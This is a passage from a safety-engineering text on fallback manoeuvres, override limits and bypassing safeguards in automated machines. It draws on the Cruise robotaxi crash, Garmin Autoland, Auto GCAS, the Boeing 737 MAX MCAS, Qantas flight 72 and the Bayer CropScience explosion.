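| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
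| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

In the last three states, a field team retrieves the car. The order of the states makes sense for faults inside the car, since a car that can still steer should get out of traffic. But the order depends only on what the car can do, not on whether someone might be beside or underneath it.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The filing contains a law firm's report on the crash and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Both were commissioned, and the public version has many redactions, but the times and speeds below come from the car's recordings. Times are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

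| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian lands in the car's lane, about 21 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
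| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

Between the two stops the car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent traced the second movement to an error in how the collision software located the impact. The software relied on the positions of objects that the sensors had tracked just beforehand. At that moment the laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one, and its response was to pull over in the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have called for an emergency stop.

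The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have met that requirement by staying there. But its map misplaced the lane's edge, and the software rejected the position. The car apparently would have stayed there if either the impact location or the map had been correct.

Better recognition of pedestrians would not have been enough, because the software lacked the pedestrian's position. It had stopped consistently classifying her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the choice of manoeuvre, because the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. One camera showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car came to rest, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them.

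*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) is more critical than the commissioned reports. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the car moved again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone could look at the scene. Cruise's remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. If the car had waited little more than three seconds after first stopping, a staff member would have been connected before it moved again, but would still have needed time to understand what had happened.

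Koopman suggests that the design may have been a response to criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. The manoeuvre's goal is called the "minimal risk condition", a name that may also encourage too much confidence. As Koopman notes, the standard that defines the term does not require the risk to be the lowest available, and in this case moving the car created more risk than it could have removed.

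The car also lacked a good test for when to abandon the pull-over. One wheel began to spin at 3.8 seconds because the pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, but the car did not begin to stop until two seconds later. If it had not stopped then, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to Koopman.

### A fallback that has to land an aircraft

An aircraft in flight has to complete a long task before it can stop. Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for smaller aircraft, does this without a pilot. Anyone on board can start it with a button, and it starts automatically if the pilot does nothing for a certain time or the cabin loses pressure. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes how the system picks an airport, flies there, announces its intentions by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts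 down the engines.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically and flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, where it landed safely.

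Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports the operator's statement that the pilots were never incapacitated. The headline could mislead, because the operator said the system switched itself on and the crew chose to leave it on. According to the operator, the pilots were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the aircraft had lost pressure. The emergency system was also "all-or-nothing", so they could not keep only the parts they wanted. They monitored the system as it flew and were ready to take over. The operator said the pilot's emergency authority under US aviation rules gave the crew the right to make that choice.

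The operator has an interest in presenting the crew's decision favorably, but other sources support the main facts. Garmin confirmed the activation and the landing. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quotes a statement from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the aircraft had landed safely after losing contact with air traffic control, and that the agency was investigating.

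Like the Cruise car, Autoland acted on a wrong assumption. It announced "pilot incapacitation" by radio while both pilots were awake. The controller treated the King Air as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. The error did little harm, because Autoland would have flown to a runway whether the pilots were unconscious or only busy. In San Francisco, by contrast, the car's error about the impact determined which manoeuvre it made. Where possible, designers should prefer a fallback that works under several explanations of the emergency, because the system may act on the wrong one.

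A general response may not suit the particular emergency. One reader commenting on Ryan's article argued that the King Air could have descended sooner by turning west towards lower ground, which matters when the cabin has no pressure, though investigators may disagree. Autoland also has firm limits in dealing with other traffic, closed runways and new routes from controllers, according to Fliegerfaust's aviation blog post *Garmin Autoland system*, so it needs other people to clear the way.

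By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but the Colorado landing was still its only recorded use in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success cannot rule out even a 90% failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level, so the case for trusting Autoland still depends on its design and certification.

### Listing and ranking the fallbacks

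The designer should first list everything the machine could do in an emergency, including crude options such as cutting the power. Each option needs a note of which parts must be working, what must be true of the surroundings, and when the machine should abandon it. For a walking robot in the warehouse, the list might look like this:

| Fallback | Parts that must work | Surroundings it needs | Abandon it if |
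|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to a marked bay and kneel | Balance, legs, scanner and map | A clear route, and nobody touching the robot | Anything touches the robot or blocks the route |
| Stand still with the power on | Balance and battery | Firm floor | Balance gets worse or the battery runs low |
| Kneel, then cut the power | Balance and legs, for about 2 seconds | Clear floor under the robot | Something obstructs a leg |
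| Cut the power at once | None | Nobody within 1.6 m | Impossible once the robot is falling |

The next step is to rank the options separately for each kind of emergency. If the battery is low and the aisle is empty, walking to the bay ranks first. If a worker steps in front of the robot, it should stand still. If its balance is slowly getting worse, it should kneel while it still can. If someone's foot is trapped under the robot, walking or kneeling could crush it, so the robot should stand still until a person at the scene decides what to do.

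During operation, the monitor goes down the ranking for that emergency and chooses the first fallback whose conditions it can confirm. It keeps checking those conditions while the fallback is under way. If the robot is walking to the bay and something touches its leg, the robot should stop walking at once and the monitor should go back to the ranking.

Sometimes no fallback will be safe, which puts the robot's state outside the safe set. If the robot's balance fails suddenly while a worker is standing next to it, all four options could injure the worker. Ranking the options better cannot solve this, so the designer has to change how the robot ordinarily works. The site could keep people at least 1.6 m away, or the maker could fit a second battery and computer for balancing.

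### Evidence before moving again

A machine that has stopped after a possible collision must then choose whether to wait or move. If both options could lead to equally serious injuries, it should move only if moving is less likely to hurt someone.

How much evidence the car needs before moving depends heavily on the setting, as these invented figures illustrate. If a minute stopped in the lane of a quiet city street carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash, the car needs very strong evidence that nobody is underneath before it pulls over. If a minute stopped on a dark motorway carries a 1 in 100 chance, weaker evidence is enough. On a railway crossing with a train coming, waiting will almost certainly lead to a collision, so the car should move even if there is considerable doubt about whether anyone is underneath.

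The machine has to have collected the evidence after the event that made it stop. Cruise's software failed this test because it worked out the point of impact from objects tracked before the collision. The evidence also has to cover the space that the machine will move through, including the space underneath it. If no sensor covers the area under the car, failing to detect a pedestrian there does not show that the space is empty. Koopman recommends that a car not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is known, including anyone who might be under it.

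Or's definition of a "silent failure" includes any movement that the system authorizes without sufficient evidence, even if the movement turns out to be harmless. If a car pulls over blindly after a collision and hurts nobody, the maneuver would still count as a silent failure, and engineers should investigate it as one.

### Who may order a restart

Restarting takes two separate steps, a reset that clears the stop and a start command that sets the machine moving. According to the trade magazine Control Design, a category 0 stop requires a reset to the initial state under NFPA 79, a US standard for industrial machinery. In good machine design, the reset alone should not cause movement. Otherwise a technician who clears a fault at the control panel could start a robot that a colleague is still working on.

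The release rules for backup controllers cover stops caused by passers-by or faulty scanners. After a possible collision with a person, someone who can see all around and under the machine should give the start command. A remote operator can do this only if the cameras provide that view. After an automatic landing, the pilots or a ground crew take over, since the engines are already off.

Anyone at the scene should be able to keep the machine stopped. In San Francisco, emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash. They used the car's communication link to ask Cruise's remote staff to keep it still while they freed the pedestrian. It would be safer to let rescuers immobilize the car themselves, because the link might fail.

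Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had called the emergency services; a bystander made the call. The restart procedure should therefore require remote staff to call for help as soon as an injury seems possible. If nobody with authority answers, the car should stay where it is with its hazard lights on, unless it is in one of the few places, such as a railway crossing, where its designers have decided in advance that waiting is worse.

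## Setting the limits of an override

The rescuers in San Francisco needed only the power to keep the Cruise car still while they freed the pedestrian. Most overrides do more than that, and each extra power can cause harm if the person or system using it is wrong. Designers can limit an override's direction, strength and duration, and decide in advance which prevails when a person's command conflicts with a safeguard. Auto GCAS, the system that pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground, has all four kinds of limit.

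### Why preventing collisions comes last

Auto GCAS has three priorities. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an article for a US Air Force magazine, gives them in order:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. *Do not interfere.* It must stay in the background while pilots fly low, attack ground targets or fly in close formation.
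3. *Prevent collisions.* It must steer the aircraft away from the ground.

Avoiding collisions is the last priority of a collision-avoidance system. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source effort to build similar systems, explains that the system should do nothing when its data or the danger is uncertain, because a false recovery could cause a crash or lead pilots to switch the system off.

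An override that intervenes more readily can prevent fewer crashes if it leads pilots to switch it off. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cautious version would prevent 90% of crashes and no pilot would switch it off. A second version that intervenes more readily would prevent 98% when on, but three pilots in ten would switch it off. It would then prevent only 69% of crashes overall (0.98 × 0.7), although it would do better in a test.

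The rescue of the F-16 student in May 2016 satisfied all three priorities. The system's sensors were working, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and, by Shapiro's account, the ground was less than four seconds away. The automatic climb pulled 5 g, so the pilot felt five times normal weight. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder.

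Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in development tests without a failure, which supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560 in similar conditions, at 95% confidence. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in service. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts one fewer of each, presumably because it is older, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in crashes of this kind. The first two priorities may partly explain the other 2%. For example, Auto GCAS does not act when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the recovery to be safe.

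### Direction and strength

Auto GCAS on the F-16 has only one manoeuvre. Engineers can test a single manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots recognise this one because they learn to fly it in training. Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made pilots view the system much more favourably.

A single manoeuvre may not suit every aircraft. A fighter has enough thrust to climb steeply, so pulling up usually works. A slower aircraft may be unable to climb over a ridge but can turn away from it quickly. The FAA VAIL Project therefore gives such aircraft at least three options: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. The monitor then has to choose a direction as well as detect the danger.

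The 5 g pull is also weaker than a pilot can command. The student had been turning at more than 8 g before passing out. Pilots can adjust how cautious the system is. The "norm" mode keeps a generous safety buffer above the ground, and the "min" mode shrinks that buffer for low flying, which gives up some protection.

Permissive overrides need a limit on strength as well. *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report for the main US pilots' union, gives an example from the MD-90 airliner. Airlines could choose engines rated at 25,000 or 28,000 pounds of thrust, although the engines could produce more than 30,000. In an emergency, the pilot could get the extra thrust by pushing the throttles through a physical bar, which made accidental use unlikely. The engine computer still prevented the engines from spinning too fast, which kept the override within what they could withstand.

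One airline limited each engine on its Airbus A319s to 22,000 pounds of thrust, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500, and gave pilots no way to use the extra thrust in an emergency. Rogers argues that saving fuel and reducing engine wear do not justify such a limit. That seems right for an economic limit, as long as the aircraft remains controllable at the higher thrust.

### Duration

Auto GCAS's override ends by itself, because the system holds its manoeuvre only until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The system notifies the pilot when the manoeuvre starts and when it ends. A fixed time limit would work less well, because a five-second pull might be too short for a steep dive and needlessly long for a shallow one.

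If the pilot is still unconscious and the aircraft starts to dive again, the same test can trigger another recovery. Repetition is fairly safe here because each recovery requires a new prediction of a collision and moves the aircraft away from the ground. On the Boeing 737 MAX, however, a modest automatic command repeated until pilots could not overcome it.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US rules allow. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. MCAS responds to a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. It tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, which makes the column heavier to pull. It works only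 when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up.

On 29 October 2018, a miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a falsely high angle of attack. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots used electric switches to trim it back up. But releasing those switches reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* counts 24 rounds before the pilots lost control. All 189 people aboard died. On 10 March 2019, false data from one sensor also activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

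A single command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. Suppose the pilots trim back only 1.5 degrees after each full command. The stabiliser then ends up 1 degree further from its starting position each time, and after five commands it is 5 degrees away, twice as far as one command could move it. Eventually the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

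FAA (2020), the US regulator's review of the MAX, describes the main changes:

| Feature | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One faulty sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS compares two sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | The pilot's use of the trim switches reset MCAS | MCAS activates once, and again only after the measured angle has fallen |
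| Strength | Each command added a fixed movement, wherever the stabiliser already was | Movement totals 2.5 degrees at most, and stops while the pilot can still control the aircraft with the column |
| Warning | The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The alert works on every MAX |

A further monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down faulty stabiliser commands from either.

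Pilots could override MCAS even in the original design. The trim switches interrupted it, and two cut-out switches on the centre console disabled it. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a crew facing the same fault used the cut-out switches and landed safely. The FAA took this as evidence that an average crew could cope using existing procedures. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure, but the Ethiopian Airlines crash happened four months later.

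One crew's success was weak evidence. The FAA later required that safe flight after such a failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing's *737 Updates* says pilots can still override MCAS at any time, but the limits on how many times and how strongly MCAS can act probably matter more.

The new sensor check can detect that the two sensors disagree but often cannot identify which one is wrong, so the computer has to turn MCAS off. The pilot then loses the heavier column feel near a stall. The FAA accepted this after tests showed that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules with or without MCAS.

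### When the pilot and the safeguard disagree

Early test versions of Auto GCAS always let the pilot override the recovery, because pilots insisted on final authority. The engineers changed their minds after testing this. A catalogue of aviation hazards by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, as saying that overriding a hard recovery for only 0.3 seconds made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more altitude.

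The student's dive shows how this can happen. The aircraft fell about 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds, or more than 900 feet per second. At that speed, if the pilot's input only delays the recovery by 0.3 seconds, the aircraft loses about 270 more feet of altitude, and it loses even more if the input is in the wrong direction.

The engineers therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw controls during a recovery. The pilot can still pull the nose up harder, as the student did after waking. To stop the recovery, the pilot must press a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or push the stick with 19 pounds of force. This lets a pilot take control deliberately without letting a confused pilot's small movements stop the recovery.

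This arrangement can also delay a pilot who sees a danger missing from the system's terrain map, such as another aircraft, because the pilot has to press the paddle before turning away. The engineers evidently judged that this would matter less often than a disoriented pilot rolling the wrong way.

### Hard and soft flight limits

Airliners with computerised controls have to resolve conflicts between the pilot's commands and the computer's limits throughout the flight. Airbus uses hard limits, which in normal operation prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, flying it too fast, banking it too steeply or overloading its structure. Boeing uses soft limits on the 777 and later computer-controlled models. As the aircraft approaches a limit, the controls become heavier and warnings sound, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it. The 777 also has a guarded switch that turns off the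 main flight control computers. Rogers found no comparable switch on Airbus aircraft.

The case for hard limits is that they let a pilot in danger pull the stick all the way back without worrying about a stall. Rogers's committee tested this by flying simulated escapes from a collision with the ground in an Airbus A330 and a Boeing 777. Neither type had a clear advantage when pilots made a set control input. But when pilots flew to a target, they reached it faster and more consistently in the A330.

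Pilots have to trust a hard limit to get this benefit. Airbus recommended pulling the stick fully back, but none of its US airline customers taught that procedure at the time, because none thought it prudent.

Airbus' *Flight envelope protection* (2023) says that loss-of-control accidents have fallen by 89% on the latest generations of aircraft with such protection. This supports flight limits in general, although newer aircraft also have other improvements. It does not show that hard limits are better than soft ones, because Airbus' list of protected aircraft includes the Boeing 777 and 787, whose pilots can override the limits.

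The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. Rogers gives several examples:

- In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 skimmed along a wet runway without enough weight on its wheels for the computers to register a landing. They locked out reverse thrust, and the aircraft could not stop in time.
- The F-16's designers did not foresee a particular kind of deep stall. Its hard limits denied pilots the control movements they needed to escape, so they had to eject. Engineers later added a manual override.
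- A lightning strike welded both angle-of-attack sensors on an aircraft in place, and false readings like these can trigger a stall protection that the pilot then has to fight.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (1999) describes how the crew of a China Airlines 747 exceeded the usual 2.5 g design limit in 1985 while recovering from a high-speed upset. A hard limit would have prevented them from doing so. But Airbus' limits on bank and speed are meant to keep an aircraft out of such a situation, so the case does not clearly favour either design.

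After the flights, Rogers's test pilots still preferred soft limits, a preference they called a subjective judgement about unforeseen situations. They also suggested hard limits with an instinctive cut-out switch, similar to the paddle in the F-16. An industry recommendation recorded in SKYbrary's *SE040* allows either hard or soft limits for new aircraft.

The choice also depends on the equipment. Boeing's large control column can become noticeably heavier near a limit. Rogers cites unpublished research suggesting that this added resistance works poorly on a small sidestick like Airbus's, so Airbus may have had little choice.

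### When bad data triggers a hard limit

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when the Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the cause in *In-flight upset* (2011).

The aircraft had three units supplying flight data, and one had begun sending brief, false spikes. For angle of attack, the flight computers normally averaged the readings from units 1 and 2 and used unit 3 as a check. When one reading jumped, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present when that period ended, they accepted the new reading. In this case, they averaged a false reading of 50.6 degrees with a true one of 2.3 and got about 26.

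That figure falsely indicated a stall. Two automatic protections together moved the elevators, which raise or lower the nose, by 10 degrees, and the aircraft pitched down. The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but it had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The pitch-down threw people against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. Less than three minutes later, the aircraft pitched down again, less sharply, and the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

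Airbus says its protections remain available after any single system failure. On this flight, a single faulty unit left the protections available but acting on false data. A monitor should therefore check whether its data is believable as well as whether its parts are running.

Soft limits might have let the captain counter the first pitch-down sooner, but probably not soon enough to prevent every injury. An off switch would have been more useful before the second pitch-down, but the crew would have needed to know that a flight protection was responsible. After the first pitch-down, the crew received fault messages for two of the flight control computers, and they were still working through these messages when the aircraft pitched down again.

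Other limits kept the accident from getting worse. The protections could not have moved the elevators much further, and the computers reduced the protections after the second pitch-down. Close to the ground, neither protection could have reacted to these spikes. The aircraft lost 690 feet in the first pitch-down, and the investigators thought it very unlikely that the fault could have destroyed it. MCAS lacked comparable limits and acted much closer to the ground.

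The investigators knew of no other such pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, but Airbus still redesigned the calculation. The accident strengthens the case for a deliberate way to turn hard limits off, but one accident does not show that the limits are a bad choice, since they may prevent many more accidents than they cause.

### Automatic braking and speed limits in cars

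A driver can override a safeguard for a moment, by steering or accelerating, or switch it off for the whole trip. Europe's General Safety Regulation, as adopted in 2019, has separate rules for each:

| Function | Override while driving | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | The driver must be able to override it | Allowed, but only through a sequence of actions |
| Intelligent speed assistance, which warns or gently resists when the car exceeds the speed limit | The driver must be able to go faster | Allowed |

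Both functions must turn back on when the driver next starts the car. The EU has required them in all new cars since July 2024.

The US approach to braking is stricter in one respect. A federal standard issued in 2024 requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks, and generally bars manufacturers from fitting a control solely for switching it off, with an exception for police vehicles. The standard originally set a deadline of September 2029, so whether a driver can switch off the braking in a present-day car depends on the model. The standard does not require speed assistance, and no other federal standard required it for private cars at the time. Designers should check the current text and dates in both places.

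The European distinction makes sense. Speed assistance can misread a sign or use an old map, and a driver may need to accelerate out of danger, so it works as a soft limit. Emergency braking matters most when the driver has failed to react. A driver who switches it off after one false alarm may forget to turn it back on, which is a good reason for the car to do so automatically.

### Limits for the warehouse robot

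The decision table for the warehouse robot lets the floor supervisor approve a trip through a pedestrian zone. The permission could have these limits, with invented figures for a 12-metre crossing:

| Rule | Setting | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate activation | The supervisor turns a key at the zone and holds a button for two seconds | The supervisor has to walk there |
| Bounded strength | One marked path, at no more than 0.3 metres per second | The crossing takes 40 seconds instead of 10 |
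| Automatic expiry | The permission lasts 60 seconds | A delay may mean asking again |
| Clear display | A lamp on the robot shows that it has special permission | Staff have to learn and maintain another signal |

The speed limit cuts the robot's stopping distance, including the margin, from 0.95 m to about 0.30 m. The monitor keeps checking for people throughout, so the supervisor's approval suspends only the ban on entering the zone. Only granting the permission requires deliberate activation. Anyone can stop the robot with a single press, because two seconds is too long to wait when someone is in its path.

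The expiry time in the table is not enough by itself, because a robot that enters after 50 seconds will still be among pedestrians when its permission runs out. It should enter only during the first 20 seconds, when there is still time for the full crossing. If someone delays it and the permission expires on the way, the robot should abandon the job but still be allowed to back out slowly along a clear path. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by ending its override when the danger has passed.

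The display has to show who is in control even when several things are going wrong. ALPA Japan, a pilots' association, asks in its position paper *Crew awareness of and authority over systems affecting flight path and energy* for a clear indication of every automatic change that affects the flight path, and an immediate way to undo it. The Qantas crew had neither, and they were distracted by messages that kept scrolling across their screen and alarms they could not silence. They thought the controls had reverted to the most basic mode, in which the computers pass on the pilot's commands directly, but some computer assistance remained. The robot's permission lamp should therefore have only one meaning and be separate from the screen that lists its faults.

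## Suspending a safeguard on purpose

The supervisor's key lets the warehouse robot into a pedestrian zone, but the monitor goes on checking for people. A bypass goes further and switches off the check itself. Sometimes there are good reasons to do this:

- A technician has to replace a temperature sensor without shutting down the whole plant.
- A low-flow trip would stop a plant from starting, because its pumps have not yet reached full speed.
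- A faulty sensor reports a danger that staff have confirmed is not there.
- A robot arm has pinned someone, and rescuers must release its stop to move it away.

Designers can remove some of these needs. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2018), guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), recommends enough spare sensors that a technician can repair one while the others keep the safeguard working. For start-up, it suggests an automatic bypass that begins only under set conditions and ends after a set time.

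### What a bypass costs

The plant whose temperature runs away once in ten years has, on average, 100 runaways in 1,000 years, and a trip that fails on 1% of demands misses one of them.

Now suppose staff bypass the trip for 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. On average, one of the 100 runaways will happen during a bypass, and the trip will fail in 1% of the other 99. That makes 1.99 unprotected runaways, so less than four days of bypass a year roughly doubles the risk.

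| Time in bypass each year | Unprotected runaways in 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| 9 hours (0.1%) | 1.1 |
| 88 hours (1%) | 2.0 |
| 18 days (5%) | 6.0 |
| All year | 100 |

The same 88 hours cause a larger proportional increase when the trip is more reliable. If the trip failed on only one demand in 1,000, they would raise the figure from 0.1 to 1.1, an elevenfold increase.

This calculation is based on a runaway being no more likely during a bypass than at any other time. If staff do the work while the reactor is cold and empty, the bypass adds almost no risk. Bypassing the trip during start-up is much riskier. If a tenth of all runaways happen during the 88 hours when the trip is off, the plant will have about 11 unprotected runaways in 1,000 years.

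Substitute protection recovers most of the loss. If an operator watches a separate thermometer throughout each bypass and fails to act one time in ten, HSE's typical rate, the total falls from 1.99 to 1.09. This assumes that runaways are spread evenly over the year.

Forgetting to end a bypass can add far more risk than the planned bypass does. An eight-hour bypass has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of coinciding with a runaway. If everyone forgets about it for a year, the chance is nearly 1 in 10.

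### The procedure, step by step

For the temperature sensor, a sound procedure might run as follows:

1. The technician requests a bypass of one named sensor. The label on the device has to match the request, or someone may disable the wrong one.
2. The technician gives a reason. "The sensor reads 8 degrees high against two others" is a good one. "It keeps tripping" is not, because the trip may be right.
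3. An engineer checks what the sensor protects against and what else is happening at the plant. AIChE advises caution if the plant is unstable, and advises against combining a bypass with another non-routine change.
4. Someone outside the task approves or refuses the request. This person needs enough time, since AIChE warns that pressure to issue permits can lead to a "seems OK to proceed" attitude.
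5. Substitute protection starts before the bypass does. An operator goes to a separate thermometer, checks that it works, and has written orders to cut the heat at a stated temperature.
6. The bypass gets a time limit, perhaps four hours. Any extension needs a new approval.
7. A lamp in the control room shows that the trip is off, and each shift tells the next one about it.
8. The technician restores the trip and tests it, and a second person confirms that it works.
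9. Someone reviews the record later and looks for bypasses that keep recurring.

Under the process-plant standard IEC 61511, a plant may keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that the compensating measures reduce the risk enough, according to clauses quoted in a Schneider Electric leaflet. Operators must also learn when they may use each bypass switch.

If the time limit expires while the sensor is still disconnected, the restored trip may shut the plant down. That is acceptable where stopping is safe. Elsewhere, an alarm should sound well before the limit so that somebody can finish the work or ask for more time.

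Rescuers cannot wait for nine steps while someone is trapped, so the site should do the risk check and approval in advance. For instance, it should decide who may release a robot's brakes by hand and how they should support the arm. Rescuers can then act at once, with the review done afterwards.

### The Bayer CropScience explosion

On 28 August 2008, a 4,500-gallon vessel exploded at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Two workers died, and the county's emergency director told about 40,000 residents to stay indoors. The account below follows the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011).

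Operators used the vessel to break down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent, a reaction that gives off heat. They were supposed to fill the vessel to about 30% with clean solvent, heat it to 135 °C, and only then feed in the waste. At that temperature methomyl breaks down as it arrives, but in a cooler vessel it builds up, and a large amount may then react at once.

An interlock, a safeguard that blocks an action until certain conditions are met, kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough. But operators said the heater could reach only about 130 °C. Some had become used to bypassing the interlock when the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of its target and letting the reaction supply the rest of the heat. In those earlier start-ups, the vessel already held hot solvent, and the reaction stayed under control.

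In August 2008 the unit was restarting with a new computer control system that nobody had fully tested. The staff skipped the solvent and heating steps. At about 4 a.m. an operator opened the feed valve into a nearly empty vessel, with the temperature interlock bypassed. Programmers had also left a bypass on a second interlock, which should have kept the valve shut until liquid was circulating.

By early evening the vessel was about 30% full, and its temperature was only 60 to 65 °C. The temperature then climbed for nearly four hours, until the gas overwhelmed the relief system. Control room staff suspected a blocked vent and sent two workers to look. They were near the vessel when it burst, and both died.

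The bypass was one failure among many:

| What went wrong | How the bypassed interlocks bear on it |
|---|---|
| Nobody filled the vessel with solvent or heated it | The temperature interlock would have kept the feed valve shut |
| A closed steam valve disabled the heater | The feed would probably have stayed shut until someone found the closed valve |
| Faults upstream raised the methomyl in the feed to as much as 40%, against a usual 22% | None of the feed valve's interlocks measured concentration |
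| Staff took no samples from the vessel and did not act on laboratory results from upstream | A separate failure, which removed another warning |
| Training was poor, and the night shift did not tell the day shift that the feed had started | Separate failures, which made the others more likely |

The explosion probably would not have happened without the bypass, since a working interlock would have stopped anyone from feeding a cold, empty vessel. Earlier start-ups show that the bypass alone was not enough to cause an explosion. Even with working interlocks, the start-up might have been unsafe, because a properly heated vessel would still have received feed nearly twice as strong as normal. The Chemical Safety Board does not name the bypass among its five causes, but it does include feeding the vessel before filling and heating it. Elsewhere in its report, the Board calls the two interlocks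 the most important protection against a build-up of methomyl.

Methomyl that should have formed crystals stayed dissolved and raised the liquid level in the centrifuges, which tripped. The operators blamed an electrical fault, bypassed that trip too and ran the centrifuges by hand. The bypass hid a sign of the excess methomyl that later reached the vessel.

Several steps of the procedure would have helped. Changing a safety interlock required a password that operators did not have, but supervisors commonly stayed logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome safeguards during start-up. Operators therefore did not have to request a bypass, and nobody outside the task had a chance to refuse it. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, a fuller version of the AIChE guidance from AIChE's process safety centre, CCPS, warns against openly sharing such passwords.

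A review of past bypasses should have identified the heater as the cause. The interlock was set at 135 °C, but the heater stopped at 130 °C, so operators had to bypass the interlock at every start-up. Engineers could have repaired the heater or determined whether a lower limit was safe. By using the bypass, operators in effect lowered the limit themselves, without recording the change or setting a new minimum.

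It is unclear how much managers knew. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that management was too far removed from the work to know that some operators bypassed critical interlocks. But according to a statement in its press release *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion*, earlier bypasses took place "with managers' knowledge". Each account could be true of a different level of management, since the supervisors who left their logins open presumably knew why.

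The company's hazard analysis had also counted on the interlocks to prevent this kind of accident. If operators bypass an interlock at every start-up, its probability of failure on demand for start-up hazards is close to 100%, however reliable the device is. The Board therefore recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses examine deliberate bypassing as a separate risk. After a fatal explosion in the same unit in 1993, under a previous owner, investigators had asked for better procedures for bypassing safeguards during start-up.

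### Robots in teaching mode

A technician who programs an industrial robot by guiding it through a task often has to stand next to the arm. During normal operation, a fence surrounds the robot, and opening the gate stops the robot. Manual teaching mode suspends the gate switch and replaces it with two other protections.

One is low speed. ISO 10218 limits the arm in this mode to 250 millimetres per second. If the technician takes half a second to react, the arm moves 12.5 centimetres. At a working speed of 2 metres per second, it would move a metre.

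The other is a hold-to-run device, which lets the arm move only while the technician holds a switch. The usual switch has three positions, and the arm can move only in the middle one. The arm stops if the technician lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either.

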